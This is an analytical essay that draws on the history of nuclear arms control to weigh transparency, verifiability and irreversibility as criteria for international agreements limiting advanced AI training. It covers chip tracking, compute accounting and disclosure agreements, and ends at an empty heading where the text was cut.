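# Transparency, verifiability and irreversibility: nuclear disarmament principles as criteria for AI agreements

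## The three principles and their history in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Transparency, verifiability and irreversibility are three principles that states have agreed to apply when they reduce or give up nuclear weapons. Transparency means that a party discloses what it holds and does, whether voluntarily or because it is required to. Verifiability means that other parties or an inspectorate can collect and judge evidence of whether a party keeps its commitments. Irreversibility is the degree to which undoing a commitment would be costly, difficult, slow and hard to hide. These principles matter for artificial intelligence because people who propose international limits on advanced AI have taken many of their ideas about inspection from nuclear arms control.

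The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) came into force in 1970 and has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States count as nuclear-weapon states under the treaty. All the other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), while keeping the right to civilian nuclear technology. In return, Article VI commits all parties, including the five nuclear-weapon states, to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament, but it sets no deadline and no number of weapons. The parties meet about every five years to review how the treaty is working. By strong custom, they adopt a final document only by consensus, so a single government can block it.

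### From bilateral talks to the thirteen steps

Irreversibility predates its appearance in NPT documents. *The Balance of Confidence and Feasibility in Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament* (Mayhew, Sokov and Bernstein, 2025) traces it to the last years of the Cold War, when American and Soviet negotiators wrote procedures for dismantling missiles and other delivery vehicles so that neither side could secretly restore them. In 1994 the United States and Russia set up a Joint Working Group on Safeguards, Transparency and Irreversibility, which extended the idea from missiles to fissile material. Its narrow aim was to keep plutonium and highly enriched uranium that either country had declared excess to its military needs out of new weapons. The two governments planned to dilute the uranium into reactor fuel and to keep the plutonium cores of warheads, known as pits, in monitored storage. The talks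 later collapsed, but Mayhew and colleagues find that NPT parties have largely shared the group's understanding of irreversibility since 2000.

The principle entered an agreed list of disarmament steps in 2000. Few people expected much from that year's review conference. India and Pakistan had tested nuclear weapons in 1998, the US Senate had rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999, and many non-nuclear states feared that they had lost their leverage in 1995, when the parties extended the NPT indefinitely. *The 2000 NPT Review Conference* (Johnson, 2000) describes the negotiations in detail. After three weeks the committees were stuck, and the five nuclear powers then opened private talks with the New Agenda Coalition, seven non-nuclear states (Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, South Africa and Sweden) that had been pressing for practical steps towards disarmament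 since 1998.

The negotiators in that small group weakened the paragraph on irreversibility and then more or less agreed on it. Transparency was harder to settle, and was one of four points still open on 17 May, three days before the conference ended. China wanted the passage deleted or matched by a commitment not to use nuclear weapons first. It held out for a day after Russia and France accepted the package. Its ambassador said afterwards that without such pledges, and some other changes in nuclear posture, transparency would remain "empty talk".

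The 2000 NPT Review Conference's *Final Document* (2000) lists the thirteen practical steps that came out of the bargaining, and they treat the three principles unevenly. Step 5 is a single sentence on irreversibility, which is "to apply to nuclear disarmament, nuclear and other related arms control and reduction ...". It doesn't define the principle or explain how to tell whether a state has applied it. Transparency is one of six items under step 9, where it concerns only the nuclear-weapon states and is described as a "voluntary confidence-building measure". Step 12 goes a little further, since all parties are to report regularly on how they carry out Article VI. Step 13, the last, is a plan to develop the verification capabilities that a world without nuclear weapons would need, and it gives no one a right to inspect.

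Step 10 comes closest to using the principles together. The nuclear-weapon states would place surplus fissile material under IAEA or other international verification and dispose of it in ways that keep it permanently out of military programmes.

Cuba grouped transparency, verifiability and irreversibility as essential principles in a working paper for the 2005 conference, but that conference agreed on nothing of substance. The parties first made the three a single commitment in 2010, when they adopted a plan of 64 actions. According to Mayhew and Sokov's *Understanding the Principle of Irreversibility*, all parties committed themselves in Action 2 to apply "the principles of irreversibility, verifiability and transparency" in carrying out their treaty obligations. This commitment is broader than the 2000 text, since it covers every party and every obligation under the treaty, but it is no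 more precise.

### How the principles depend on one another

Suppose a state takes a hundred warheads apart and puts the pits in a guarded store. If it announces this but lets nobody in, other states cannot check the claim. If inspectors count the pits and seal the store, they verify the claim, but the state could still break the seals and rebuild the weapons, perhaps within months. If the state destroys the pits in secret, the step may be very hard to undo, but rivals cannot rely on it because they don't know it happened.

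Each principle covers a gap that the others leave. Disclosure gives inspectors a baseline to test, and inspection makes that disclosure useful to a suspicious government. Irreversibility determines how long the result will last once relations worsen and inspectors leave. Mayhew and Sokov write that the depth of verification and the extent of transparency generally depend on how much irreversibility the parties want. Irreversibility can partly substitute for monitoring, since a reduction that a state could reverse in weeks needs constant monitoring, while one that would take ten years to reverse needs less. But the most durable measures, such as dismantling whole production complexes, also tend to require the most intrusive inspection and cost the most.

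The principles are still distinct. Mayhew and colleagues cite a 2011 study in which VERTIC, a London research centre on verification, warned against conflating verification with irreversibility, since neither guarantees the other. The stored pits are an example of this.

### Why irreversibility has no agreed definition

Part of the difficulty is technical. A government can scrap its warheads, factories and plutonium, but people will still know how to build a bomb, and a state willing to bear the cost can start again. So no disarmament is literally irreversible. IAEA member states faced a version of this problem in the 1960s, when they discussed at what point nuclear material no longer needed inspection. Some ways of recovering the material were technically feasible but made no economic sense. The member states used the phrase "practically irrecoverable" but never formally defined it. Later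 attempts to define it failed because nuclear waste comes in too many forms and concentrations.

Experts have mostly responded by treating irreversibility as a matter of degree. The VERTIC study described it in terms of the cost and difficulty of going back, and laid out five possible end states along a spectrum. In 2018 the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification added two criteria: how long rebuilding would take and how likely others would be to detect it. The definition at the head of this section combines these four criteria. They make it possible to compare measures without claiming that any of them is final.

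The difficulty is also political, and the experts Mayhew and colleagues surveyed disagree about it. Rebecca Davis Gibbons and Irma Arguello think the parties need an agreed definition to make progress. Alice Spilman thinks a single detailed vision is neither necessary nor possible, and that its absence gives negotiators useful freedom. John Gower and Christine Parthemore object to the principle itself because they think it limits progress to what the five nuclear powers can agree on. Mayhew and colleagues expect a working definition, if one emerges at all, to come out of negotiations over a particular treaty. That seems right, because how much irreversibility is enough depends on what a state is giving up and whom it fears, which no general formula can settle in advance.

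### What became of the steps

The record on the thirteen steps since 2000 is poor. The table covers the five steps with the clearest tests of success. Much of it draws on *The Bomb Wins Again* (Rauf 2026), a sharply critical account of the latest review conference.

| Step agreed in 2000 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1. Bring the test ban treaty into force early | Not in force. Rauf lists nine states whose signature or ratification it still needs, among them the United States, China and Russia |
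| 2. Hold a moratorium on test explosions until then | No NPT party has carried out a nuclear test explosion since 1998, by Rauf's account, but the moratorium is under strain |
| 3. Negotiate a ban on producing fissile material for weapons, if possible within five years | The five-year target passed long ago. The parties were still disputing language on production moratoriums in 2026 |
| 7. Bring the START II arms reduction treaty into force, conclude START III and preserve the treaty limiting missile defences | None of these treaties is in force. New START, a later agreement of 2010, expired in February 2026 without a successor |
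| 8. Complete the Trilateral Initiative, under which the IAEA would verify surplus American and Russian weapons material | Ended in 2002. Mayhew and Sokov report a workable method for verifying plutonium and no answer on irreversibility |

The test ban has come closest to success. The Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* reports 187 signatures and 178 ratifications, up from 155 and 56 at the time of the 2000 conference. But ratification can be reversed. Russia's ratification just before the 2000 conference was widely welcomed, and Russia revoked it in 2023.

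The end of New START did more damage. Rauf points out that, for the first time since 1972, no agreed ceilings, inspections or data exchanges cover the American and Russian arsenals, which together hold roughly 10,000 warheads. Transparency and verification between the two countries depended on a treaty with an expiry date, and both ended when it lapsed.

The parties to the treaty failed to agree at the 2005 review conference, succeeded in 2010, and then failed at the next three conferences. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, give the immediate causes of those three failures. In 2015 the United States blocked consensus over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine. In 2026 the United States insisted on a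 passage about Iran's nuclear programme, and Iran refused to accept it.

Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, sees a pattern of deadlock over a single regional issue each time, and argues for keeping such issues from dominating the conferences. Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, is less willing to blame one paragraph, since other unresolved differences could also have sunk the final draft, in which many of the treaty's traditional supporters had lost interest by then. On either reading, the three principles did not cause the conferences to fail, and the drafts of 2015 and 2022 both reaffirmed them. This is only slightly reassuring, because a state gives up very little by reaffirming a principle that nobody has defined.

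### The drafts of 2026

Many states still supported the principles before the 2026 conference. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) records that at a preparatory meeting in 2025, Norway delivered a statement on irreversibility for 30 states, and Ireland delivered one on transparency with the support of 58. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published proposed conference text that described transparency, together with verifiability and irreversibility, as indispensable for disarmament.

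Transparency was also where the conference came closest to a practical result. *One Day To Go* (Elbahtimy, 2026) describes the draft of 21 May, known as Rev. 3. Under it, each of the five nuclear powers would have faced a session of questions about its national report at every review conference, and a UN office would have collected questions from other states beforehand. By the next day, the final draft had confined the sessions to the next review cycle, moved them into a "private plenary" and dropped the words "interactive discussion". Rauf adds that a requirement for "equal" transparency among the nuclear powers had also disappeared.

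The final draft contains less on the other two principles, verifiability and irreversibility. According to the United Nations account, which labels that draft Rev.4 (Elbahtimy and Rauf label it CRP.4), it kept references to verification. The same account reports that the drafters removed or weakened language on dismantling or converting fissile material facilities, which was about the most concrete wording on irreversibility. None of this wording has any standing because the conference president never put the draft forward for adoption.

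The drafts also addressed the use of AI in decisions about nuclear weapons, but nobody was proposing that the NPT should limit AI itself. An earlier draft, Rev. 2, called for human control over nuclear weapons "at all times" and for measures to reduce the risks from AI. Elbahtimy found that Rev. 3 replaced both with a general reference to discussions on the risks and benefits of emerging technologies. According to Rauf, only Russia had opposed the AI language. The Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026) concludes that the conference failed to address the connection between AI and nuclear weapons.

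### What AI governance has borrowed

Proposals for an agreement on advanced AI would instead limit such things as training runs (the computations that produce or improve a model) or the chips on which they run. These proposals borrow heavily from nuclear arms control on verification, less on transparency and almost nothing on irreversibility. No AI proposal is known to adopt all three principles by name. Using them as criteria for an AI agreement therefore means working out what principles that states wrote for warheads and plutonium would require for chips and models.

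Whether applying these principles to AI agreements makes sense depends on how far one trusts the comparison with nuclear weapons. Panda and LaRoche criticised that comparison in 2026, and the NPT's history also gives reasons to doubt it. The treaty relies on a distinction between weapons and peaceful uses, which inspectors can check because bombs need particular materials. With AI, the same chips can train a model for drug discovery or for cyberattacks. Plutonium is also scarce and impossible to duplicate, whereas anyone who obtains a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can copy them like any other file. Finally, the NPT limited the recognised nuclear powers to five at a time when few states had the bomb. Most governments seem unlikely to accept a similar list for a technology that they expect to run much of their economy.

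The usual reply is that nuclear verification methods can apply to AI even if the strategic situation differs. Declaring what one holds, counting it, and admitting inspectors to look for discrepancies do not depend on deterrence or on the size of anyone's arsenal. The nuclear record offers support for this. Mayhew and Sokov note that arms control treaties focused on delivery vehicles instead of warheads or fissile material because rules for counting delivery vehicles were easier to devise. Negotiators have thus long counted a proxy for the thing that worried them, and chips would play roughly the same part in an AI agreement.

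The reply is a good one, but it covers the three principles unequally. It works best for verification. It works less well for transparency, because a government's willingness to disclose depends on what rivals could do with the information, which is an entirely strategic matter (China's position in 2000 is an example). It works least well for irreversibility, because how hard a step is to undo depends on what is given up, and a method that works for uranium may not work for a file. A sound method also does not create the will to use it. The Trilateral Initiative had a workable way to verify plutonium when new administrations in Washington and Moscow lost interest.

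## Transparency and the cost of disclosure

Transparency rules in nuclear arms control have ranged from requiring a state to give a rival the recordings of its missile tests to letting governments largely decide what to report. The strictest rules were in START I, the 1991 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union to reduce their long-range nuclear forces. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, each side told the other the number and location of its strategic delivery vehicles (missiles and bombers), reported any changes, and let inspectors check the figures at short notice.

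START I also covered telemetry, the measurements that a missile transmits by radio during a test flight so that engineers can judge its performance. A rival who can read these signals can estimate the weight of the missile's payload, among other things, so the treaty banned encrypting them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Telemetric Information* explains that the testing side also had to hand over tapes of the signals. Raw recordings are hard to interpret, and the US State Department's *Annex 2 to the Telemetry Protocol* required the testing side to supply summaries, interpretive data and a profile of the missile's acceleration at the same time.

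Each government had to share some of this information with the other but did not have to share it with its own citizens. The US State Department's *Annex 1 to Notification Protocol* lists certain notifications as "non-releasable", including reports that a party had accidentally lost an item the treaty counted.

National reports to NPT meetings are much looser. Each government decides what to put in its report, and the five nuclear powers have never agreed on a common set of figures to report. The question sessions proposed in 2026 would have put some pressure on governments, but the draft containing them was not adopted.

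States have also disarmed with almost no transparency. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and Mikhail Gorbachev answered with similar pledges the following week. These Presidential Nuclear Initiatives took thousands of weapons out of service. They were quick largely because they had no provisions for exchanging data or admitting inspectors, but for the same reason outsiders still cannot say how fully Russia carried out its part.

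The United States and Russia tried to make their warhead stockpiles more transparent through a joint working group they had set up in 1994. Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin endorsed the effort in a May 1995 summit declaration, the *Joint Statement on the Transparency and Irreversibility* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1995). According to the Jamestown Foundation, they planned to exchange information on stockpiles and monitor each other's storage sites. Neither happened. The two sides made no progress on a legal agreement to protect the data they would exchange, and Russia in effect suspended the talks.

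Even an established data exchange can stop quickly. New START required the United States and Russia to update their data twice a year. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and missed the March update. Inside Defense, a trade publication, reported that the United States then stopped sending Russia telemetry from U.S. missile tests.

### Why states refuse deals that would benefit them

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) offers a general explanation for failures like that of 1995. An arms race is expensive, and two rivals could in principle agree on the outcome it would produce and save the money. A state can always prove that it isn't cheating by letting inspectors go wherever they like, so the usual explanation for why rivals don't agree, that each fears the other will cheat, leaves open why states refuse such inspections.

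Their model has two states. B may secretly invest in new weapons, and A tries to detect it. The investment costs B an amount k and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, A detects the attempt with probability τ. Under a deal, A rewards B for not arming, and the most A can offer is S, the value that both sides save by avoiding a race or a war. G is how much better off B would be with the new weapons than it would be after getting caught, and δ, a number just below 1, discounts the future. B will keep the deal if

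δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The left side is the reward B can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. With δ = 0.99, S = 10, G = 50 and k = 1, if a secret attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, A must be able to detect about a third of the failed ones. If the chance is 20 per cent, A must be able to detect about 87 per cent of them. Others therefore have to watch a state more closely the faster it could arm in secret.

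Spies and satellites are sometimes enough for A to verify B's compliance. When they aren't, B has to grant access, and inspectors who come to look for banned weapons will also see how B guards its bases and what it lacks. That knowledge makes attacking or out-arming B more attractive to A. If B grants too much access, A will gain more by using what it has learned than by keeping the deal, and B, foreseeing this, refuses. A deal is therefore possible only if B can safely grant enough access to satisfy A. Coe and Vaynman prove that if access carried no such risk, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat.

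Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces because they would have exposed how far its stocks of war material had run down, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". The powers did agree to limit battleships, which spies could easily count. In Iraq after 1991, American intelligence had penetrated the inspection teams and was working to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The security service that protected him was also responsible for hiding weapons programmes. Iraq obstructed visits to his palaces and to that service, and officials in Washington took this as evidence of weapons that no longer existed.

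Coe and Vaynman add that without this danger Iraq would have had no reason to refuse even the most intrusive inspections. This claim is harder to accept because, by their own account, Iraq meant to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, and permanent inspections would have prevented that. Their theory also assumes that both sides would gain from a deal. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* reasonably argues that rivals must be open to a bargain before it matters how they would monitor one.

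Negotiators can ease the trade-off by redesigning the access. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it could not accept them itself. The 1987 treaty instead gave inspectors access to far fewer places. At one missile factory, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones.

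### Why the technology matters

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) looks for the sources of this trade-off in two properties of 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. The first, distinguishability, is whether an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses can't be told apart. The second, integration, is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. The wider the use, the more unrelated secrets an inspector is likely to come across.

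Missiles became easier to distinguish from space rockets over time. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, when Soviet missiles and space rockets shared boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos and looked quite different from space launchers, and the United States stopped asking for inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the agreements that followed, though both changes probably helped. Civilian and military nuclear technology are hard to distinguish, because the same plant can enrich uranium for power stations or bombs. But nuclear technology has few uses and is separate from the rest of the economy, so governments could admit IAEA inspectors without exposing much else.

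Vaynman and Volpe call the worst combination, low distinguishability and high integration, a "dead zone". It includes drones, cyber weapons, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and space technology since 1970. The only arms control agreement they found in the dead zone was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no standing inspection system. They expect AI to end up there too, and suggest that states regulate what others do with it instead of what they possess, although states could then respond only after the damage was done.

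But their forecast is about limits on military AI. An agreement that capped every training run above a certain size would not require inspectors to tell military runs from civilian ones. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option for the interwar powers, which could have banned making any mechanised vehicles, at a huge cost to their economies. A cap on the largest training runs would affect far fewer people. But it would not solve the problem of integration, because a data centre that trains a large model may also serve businesses, the armed forces and intelligence agencies.

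### What parties to an AI agreement would declare

Proposals for AI agreements generally need some baseline declarations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for example, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the number of operations used in training and track AI chips. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) examines what else a monitor could learn from such information. The first three rows of the table build on Daley's account, and the last two extend the same reasoning to test results and incidents.

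| Declaration | Use to other parties | What else they could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inventories | A total to compare with reported use | How much computing a state could mobilise in a crisis, and where it is short |
| Data centres | Sites to watch or visit | Targets for sabotage, and which sites do national security work |
| Large training runs | Warning that a more capable model may be coming | A company's schedule and how it organises its training |
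| Test results | Evidence of what a model can do | Which attacks it could assist, and where its safeguards fail |
| Incidents | Notice of a fault that other models may share | Weaknesses that an attacker could use before the developer fixes them |

The declarations do more harm when a rival combines them. A rival can roughly estimate how efficient a developer's methods are by comparing the size of a training run with the model's public test scores. Competitors cannot easily do this now. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that public estimates of its training compute had typically been too high. The harm also depends on who receives the information. An AI agreement could copy START's "non-releasable" category, so that other governments or an inspectorate would learn of an unfixed fault before the public did.

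### A duty to declare large training runs

Daley's main example is an agreement between the United States and China under which each must declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation. These runs would remain legal as long as the parties declared them and allowed monitoring. Each side would have warning of what the other was building. Daley thinks this agreement would be weaker than a cap on capabilities but easier to reach.

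National law would require AI laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to keep tamper-evident records of how they used their chips. A technical secretariat run jointly by the two countries would receive narrowly specified reports from these records and compare them with chip inventories. If something didn't match, the secretariat could request access to a site. The parties would agree in advance on what counted as a serious breach and what the consequences would be.

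Even limited reporting would reveal more than the reports state. A series of reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and patterns of chip outages could show how reliable a country's computing base is. Analysts could combine the reports with satellite images and data on power consumption and hiring. They could also store the reports and reanalyze them years later with better AI systems, so a government deciding what to share today has to guess what those systems will be able to infer.

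Daley thinks this fear reinforces itself. A government worried about espionage restricts what it reports, which leaves its rival less sure that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival's capital cite this doubt to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard requires more intrusive monitoring, which increases the first government's worry about espionage. Better analysis software doesn't solve this problem, because it improves spying as well as detection.

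The nuclear test ban talks of 1963 are a precedent for the political part of this problem. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a complete ban, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were judgements about how much doubt a government should tolerate, not findings from seismology, and the treaty signed that year left out underground tests. But the 1987 missile treaty suggests that such a deadlock can be broken. The United States narrowed its demands, and Soviet leaders concluded that their military's secrecy hid incompetence more than strength.

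Daley's remedy, which he calls filterability, is monitoring that separates the answer to the compliance question from all other information and lets the inspected country check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. Before anyone relied on such a system, a technical body would test how much information leaked through repeated queries or in combination with other data. The sensor at the missile factory filtered information in a similar way, but for a much simpler question. For AI, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) suggests that special hardware and privacy-preserving computation could make some checks on data centres possible within a few years.

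Daley acknowledges that although researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, nobody has shown that filtering would work against a determined state across a whole agreement. Filtering also cannot restrict what intelligence agencies infer from other sources, and a government still has to decide how much remaining doubt it will accept. Daley wants jointly trusted experts to test claims about possible evasions in advance and publish their conclusions with the uncertainties, to keep opponents from raising a new hypothetical evasion whenever a deal is close.

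The example also assumes that both countries want warning. If a lead in AI could become a lasting monopoly, the country in front would have little reason to reveal its progress. In May 2026 a summit in Beijing produced a plan for a US-China dialogue on AI, but the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* observes that only Beijing announced it as a formal outcome. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want the talks to stay a modest exchange of technical practices. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends using the talks to prepare verification measures. A modest exchange would expose fewer secrets but would not give either side the warning that Daley has in mind.

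### The Paris Call

Governments and companies have so far found it easier to agree on disclosure alone, without common limits. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, signed on 9 November 2026, is an example. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists as signatories nine states, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. They agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their model evaluations in a standard format and create a public repository for them. Developers also promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate".

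*AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the signatories set no shared limits on risk and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. It is also unclear whether verification is one of the areas that need immediate results. The Dutch text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include it among them, while the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) omits the word from the same sentence.

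Such an agreement can still be useful. Coe and Vaynman point out that a state will reveal anything that works to its advantage with or without a deal, and companies presumably do the same. The Paris Call therefore adds most when it gets developers to disclose results they would rather have kept quiet. A standard format helps because a missing test is easier to notice when competitors have all reported theirs. It would also give the parties to a later, stricter agreement comparable figures to start from.

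Incident reports could be even more useful, because a warning about a dangerous fault can help other developers even without an agreed limit on model capabilities. But the signatories mostly recognised the value of better reporting and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". They also created no inspectorate with a right to see the records behind a company's published results, so other governments will often have to trust those results.

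## Verifying compute and models

### Two kinds of nuclear verification

Inspectors with a right to see a company's records would still need rules about what to look for. Proposals for AI usually take such rules from nuclear verification, which consists of two systems with different purposes. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, observes that writers on AI move freely between the two. IAEA safeguards apply within a state that has promised not to build nuclear weapons. Its government declares its nuclear material, and international inspectors check that its nuclear programme is civilian. Arms control verification applies between states that keep their weapons and check each other's compliance with negotiated terms.

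An AI agreement might need both safeguards and bilateral inspections. Checking that companies in many countries stay under a training limit would resemble safeguards, while the United States and China would probably also want to inspect each other. Safeguards deal with civilian industry, and *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) notes that verification becomes much more complex when inspectors come near weapons and related secrets. A data centre that serves both businesses and intelligence agencies would have the problems of both systems.

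The IAEA's explicit goal is to detect the diversion of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material in time for other states to respond. A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb. The agency sets it at 8 kilograms for plutonium, so inspectors don't have to account for every gram. How quickly they must detect a diversion depends on how long the state would need to turn the material into a weapon. For plutonium already separated from spent fuel, the target is about a month.

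Until the 1990s, IAEA inspectors mostly checked whether a state's declarations were correct. The discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991 showed that they also had to check whether declarations were complete. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, that gives inspectors more information and access to places a state has not declared as nuclear facilities. South Africa, which had dismantled its weapons, went further and let inspectors go anywhere at any time so they could work out what it had made.

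### Measuring a weapon without revealing it

Arms control inspectors often have to identify an object that its owner won't let them examine. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, and the two looked the same from outside. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026), experts solved this with equipment that measured neutrons. The missiles carried different arrangements of warheads, so they gave off different neutron signals, and inspectors could tell them apart without opening either one.

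The Trilateral Initiative developed this idea further between 1996 and 2002. IAEA inspectors needed evidence that a sealed container held weapons-grade plutonium, but a full radiation measurement could have revealed a warhead's design. The parties therefore agreed to check only a few attributes, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. A detector would take the full measurement behind an "information barrier", which would compare the result with the agreed values and show the inspectors only whether the container had passed. The inspectors must know that the owner hasn't rigged such a device to show a pass, and the owner must know that it doesn't leak design information. Mayhew and colleagues list the authentication of equipment among the questions the initiative never settled, and the same question would arise for any device that inspectors attached to AI chips.

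Inspection can also become cheaper with experience. START I had a 74-page inspection protocol and continuous monitoring at missile factories, a system Mayhew and Sokov describe as cumbersome and expensive. New START's negotiators were able to simplify it in 2010 because the data exchanges in both treaties tracked every missile and bomber until its elimination or conversion, so inspectors needed to check only a sample of sites. A state that falsified an entry could not know whether inspectors would pick that site. Sampling seems a better model for AI chips than constant observation, since there are too many chips to watch individually.

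### How much checking is enough

None of these systems gave certainty, so governments had to decide how much doubt they could accept. The 1963 dispute over whether to allow three or seven test ban inspections a year required this kind of judgment. In a hypothetical year, seismometers record 100 unexplained tremors, ten of which are secret nuclear tests, and inspectors choose at random which tremors to investigate. Three inspections would have about a 27 per cent chance of catching at least one test, and seven would have about a 53 per cent chance. Better seismology could reduce the number of unexplained tremors, but the American government would still have to judge whether a 53 per cent risk of exposure would deter Soviet leaders, and how much a few undetected tests would matter.

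Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Quantify* that an arms control agreement is only as strong as its ability to verify compliance. The 1963 test ban treaty fits this rule only because the two governments left out underground tests and limited the ban to explosions that each could detect with its own sensors and satellites. Negotiators of an AI agreement could do the same by limiting only the largest training runs.

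### Finding the chips

The difference between correct and complete declarations also applies to AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification in the same way. Inspectors have to check that declared computing was what the developer says it was, and that nobody is doing undeclared computing on known chips or in hidden data centres.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) begins with locating the chips. Inspectors could do this immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. Servers around the world could also locate a chip remotely by sending it a message and timing its reply. Signals take time to travel, so a quick reply would mean that the chip was close by. But the chip would sign its replies with a secret key, and anyone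 who extracted the key could fake the chip's location, so this method needs chips with better protection against tampering.

Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, because very few companies can make advanced chips, while developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites. But Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, warns that chip manufacturing may stay this concentrated for only about as long as it takes to develop the hardware for verification.

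### Checking what the chips did

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can account for how the chips are used. The operator of a data centre keeps a record of what its chips did, and inspectors check a sample of it. One way to do this is to rerun part of a declared job in a data centre that both sides trust and compare the results. The operator then has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a prohibited training run.

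Inspectors could also try to detect training from outside by monitoring power use and network traffic. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy in cooperative settings, but nobody has systematically tested them against operators who disguise their work. A simpler option is to restrict the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips that can exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with the outside, so each group could answer users' questions but could not efficiently join a large training run. They think this would need only minor changes to existing technology.

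Baker and colleagues organise the options into six layers. Any one layer, if complete, could in principle verify compliance by itself, and the others would serve as backups if it failed.

| Layer | How it would work | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Features built into chips | Chips log traces of their activity for confidential analysis | Some security features are common, but versions that could withstand a state need development |
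| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Needs development |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar instruments estimate total computation, while trusted computers rerun samples | Needs development |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through a protected channel | Could start soon |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Could start soon |
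| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, intercepted communications and hacking | In use, but outsiders find the evidence hard to check |

The verification layers that are ready all depend on people. Whistleblowing and interviews work less well when few people know about a violation or when those people are loyal or afraid. A government that tightly controls its scientists could weaken both at once, so these layers are probably less independent of each other than the technical ones are.

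Estimates of how long the technical layers would take vary. *Verification for International AI Governance* rates rules on data centre computing as unverifiable if governments adopted them today and verifiable after five years of serious effort. Its assumptions are pessimistic, including that developers can train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency. Ansari reports an estimate that chips that count their own operations would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough of them were in use. The main way to shorten this is to add devices to existing chips. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one such device in less than two years.

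For now, governments mostly rely on what developers tell them. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, but Ansari finds that the EU has no independent technical means to check the figures companies report.

### An illustrative detection goal

An AI agreement could have its own version of the IAEA's significant quantity. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the parties prohibit undeclared training runs of 10^25 FLOP or more, and that a typical chip performs 4×10^14 useful FLOP per second. Thirty days contain 2,592,000 seconds, so a run that finishes in that time needs

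10^25 ÷ (4×10^14 × 2,592,000) ≈ 9,600 chips

A monitor would therefore need to be able to find an undeclared stock of about 9,600 chips within a month. A violator willing to take six months would need only about 1,600 chips, although the monitor would also have six months to find them. More efficient algorithms would further reduce the number of chips needed for a model of the same ability.

A country could also carry out a prohibited run on chips it has declared. If it had declared a million chips, 9,600 would be slightly less than 1 per cent of them. Inspectors who could account for only 99 per cent of the declared chip-hours could not rule out a prohibited run inside buildings they visit regularly. A country with a large AI industry would need much more precise accounting than one with a small industry, just as a large nuclear plant needs more precise accounting than a research laboratory.

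### Testing the right model

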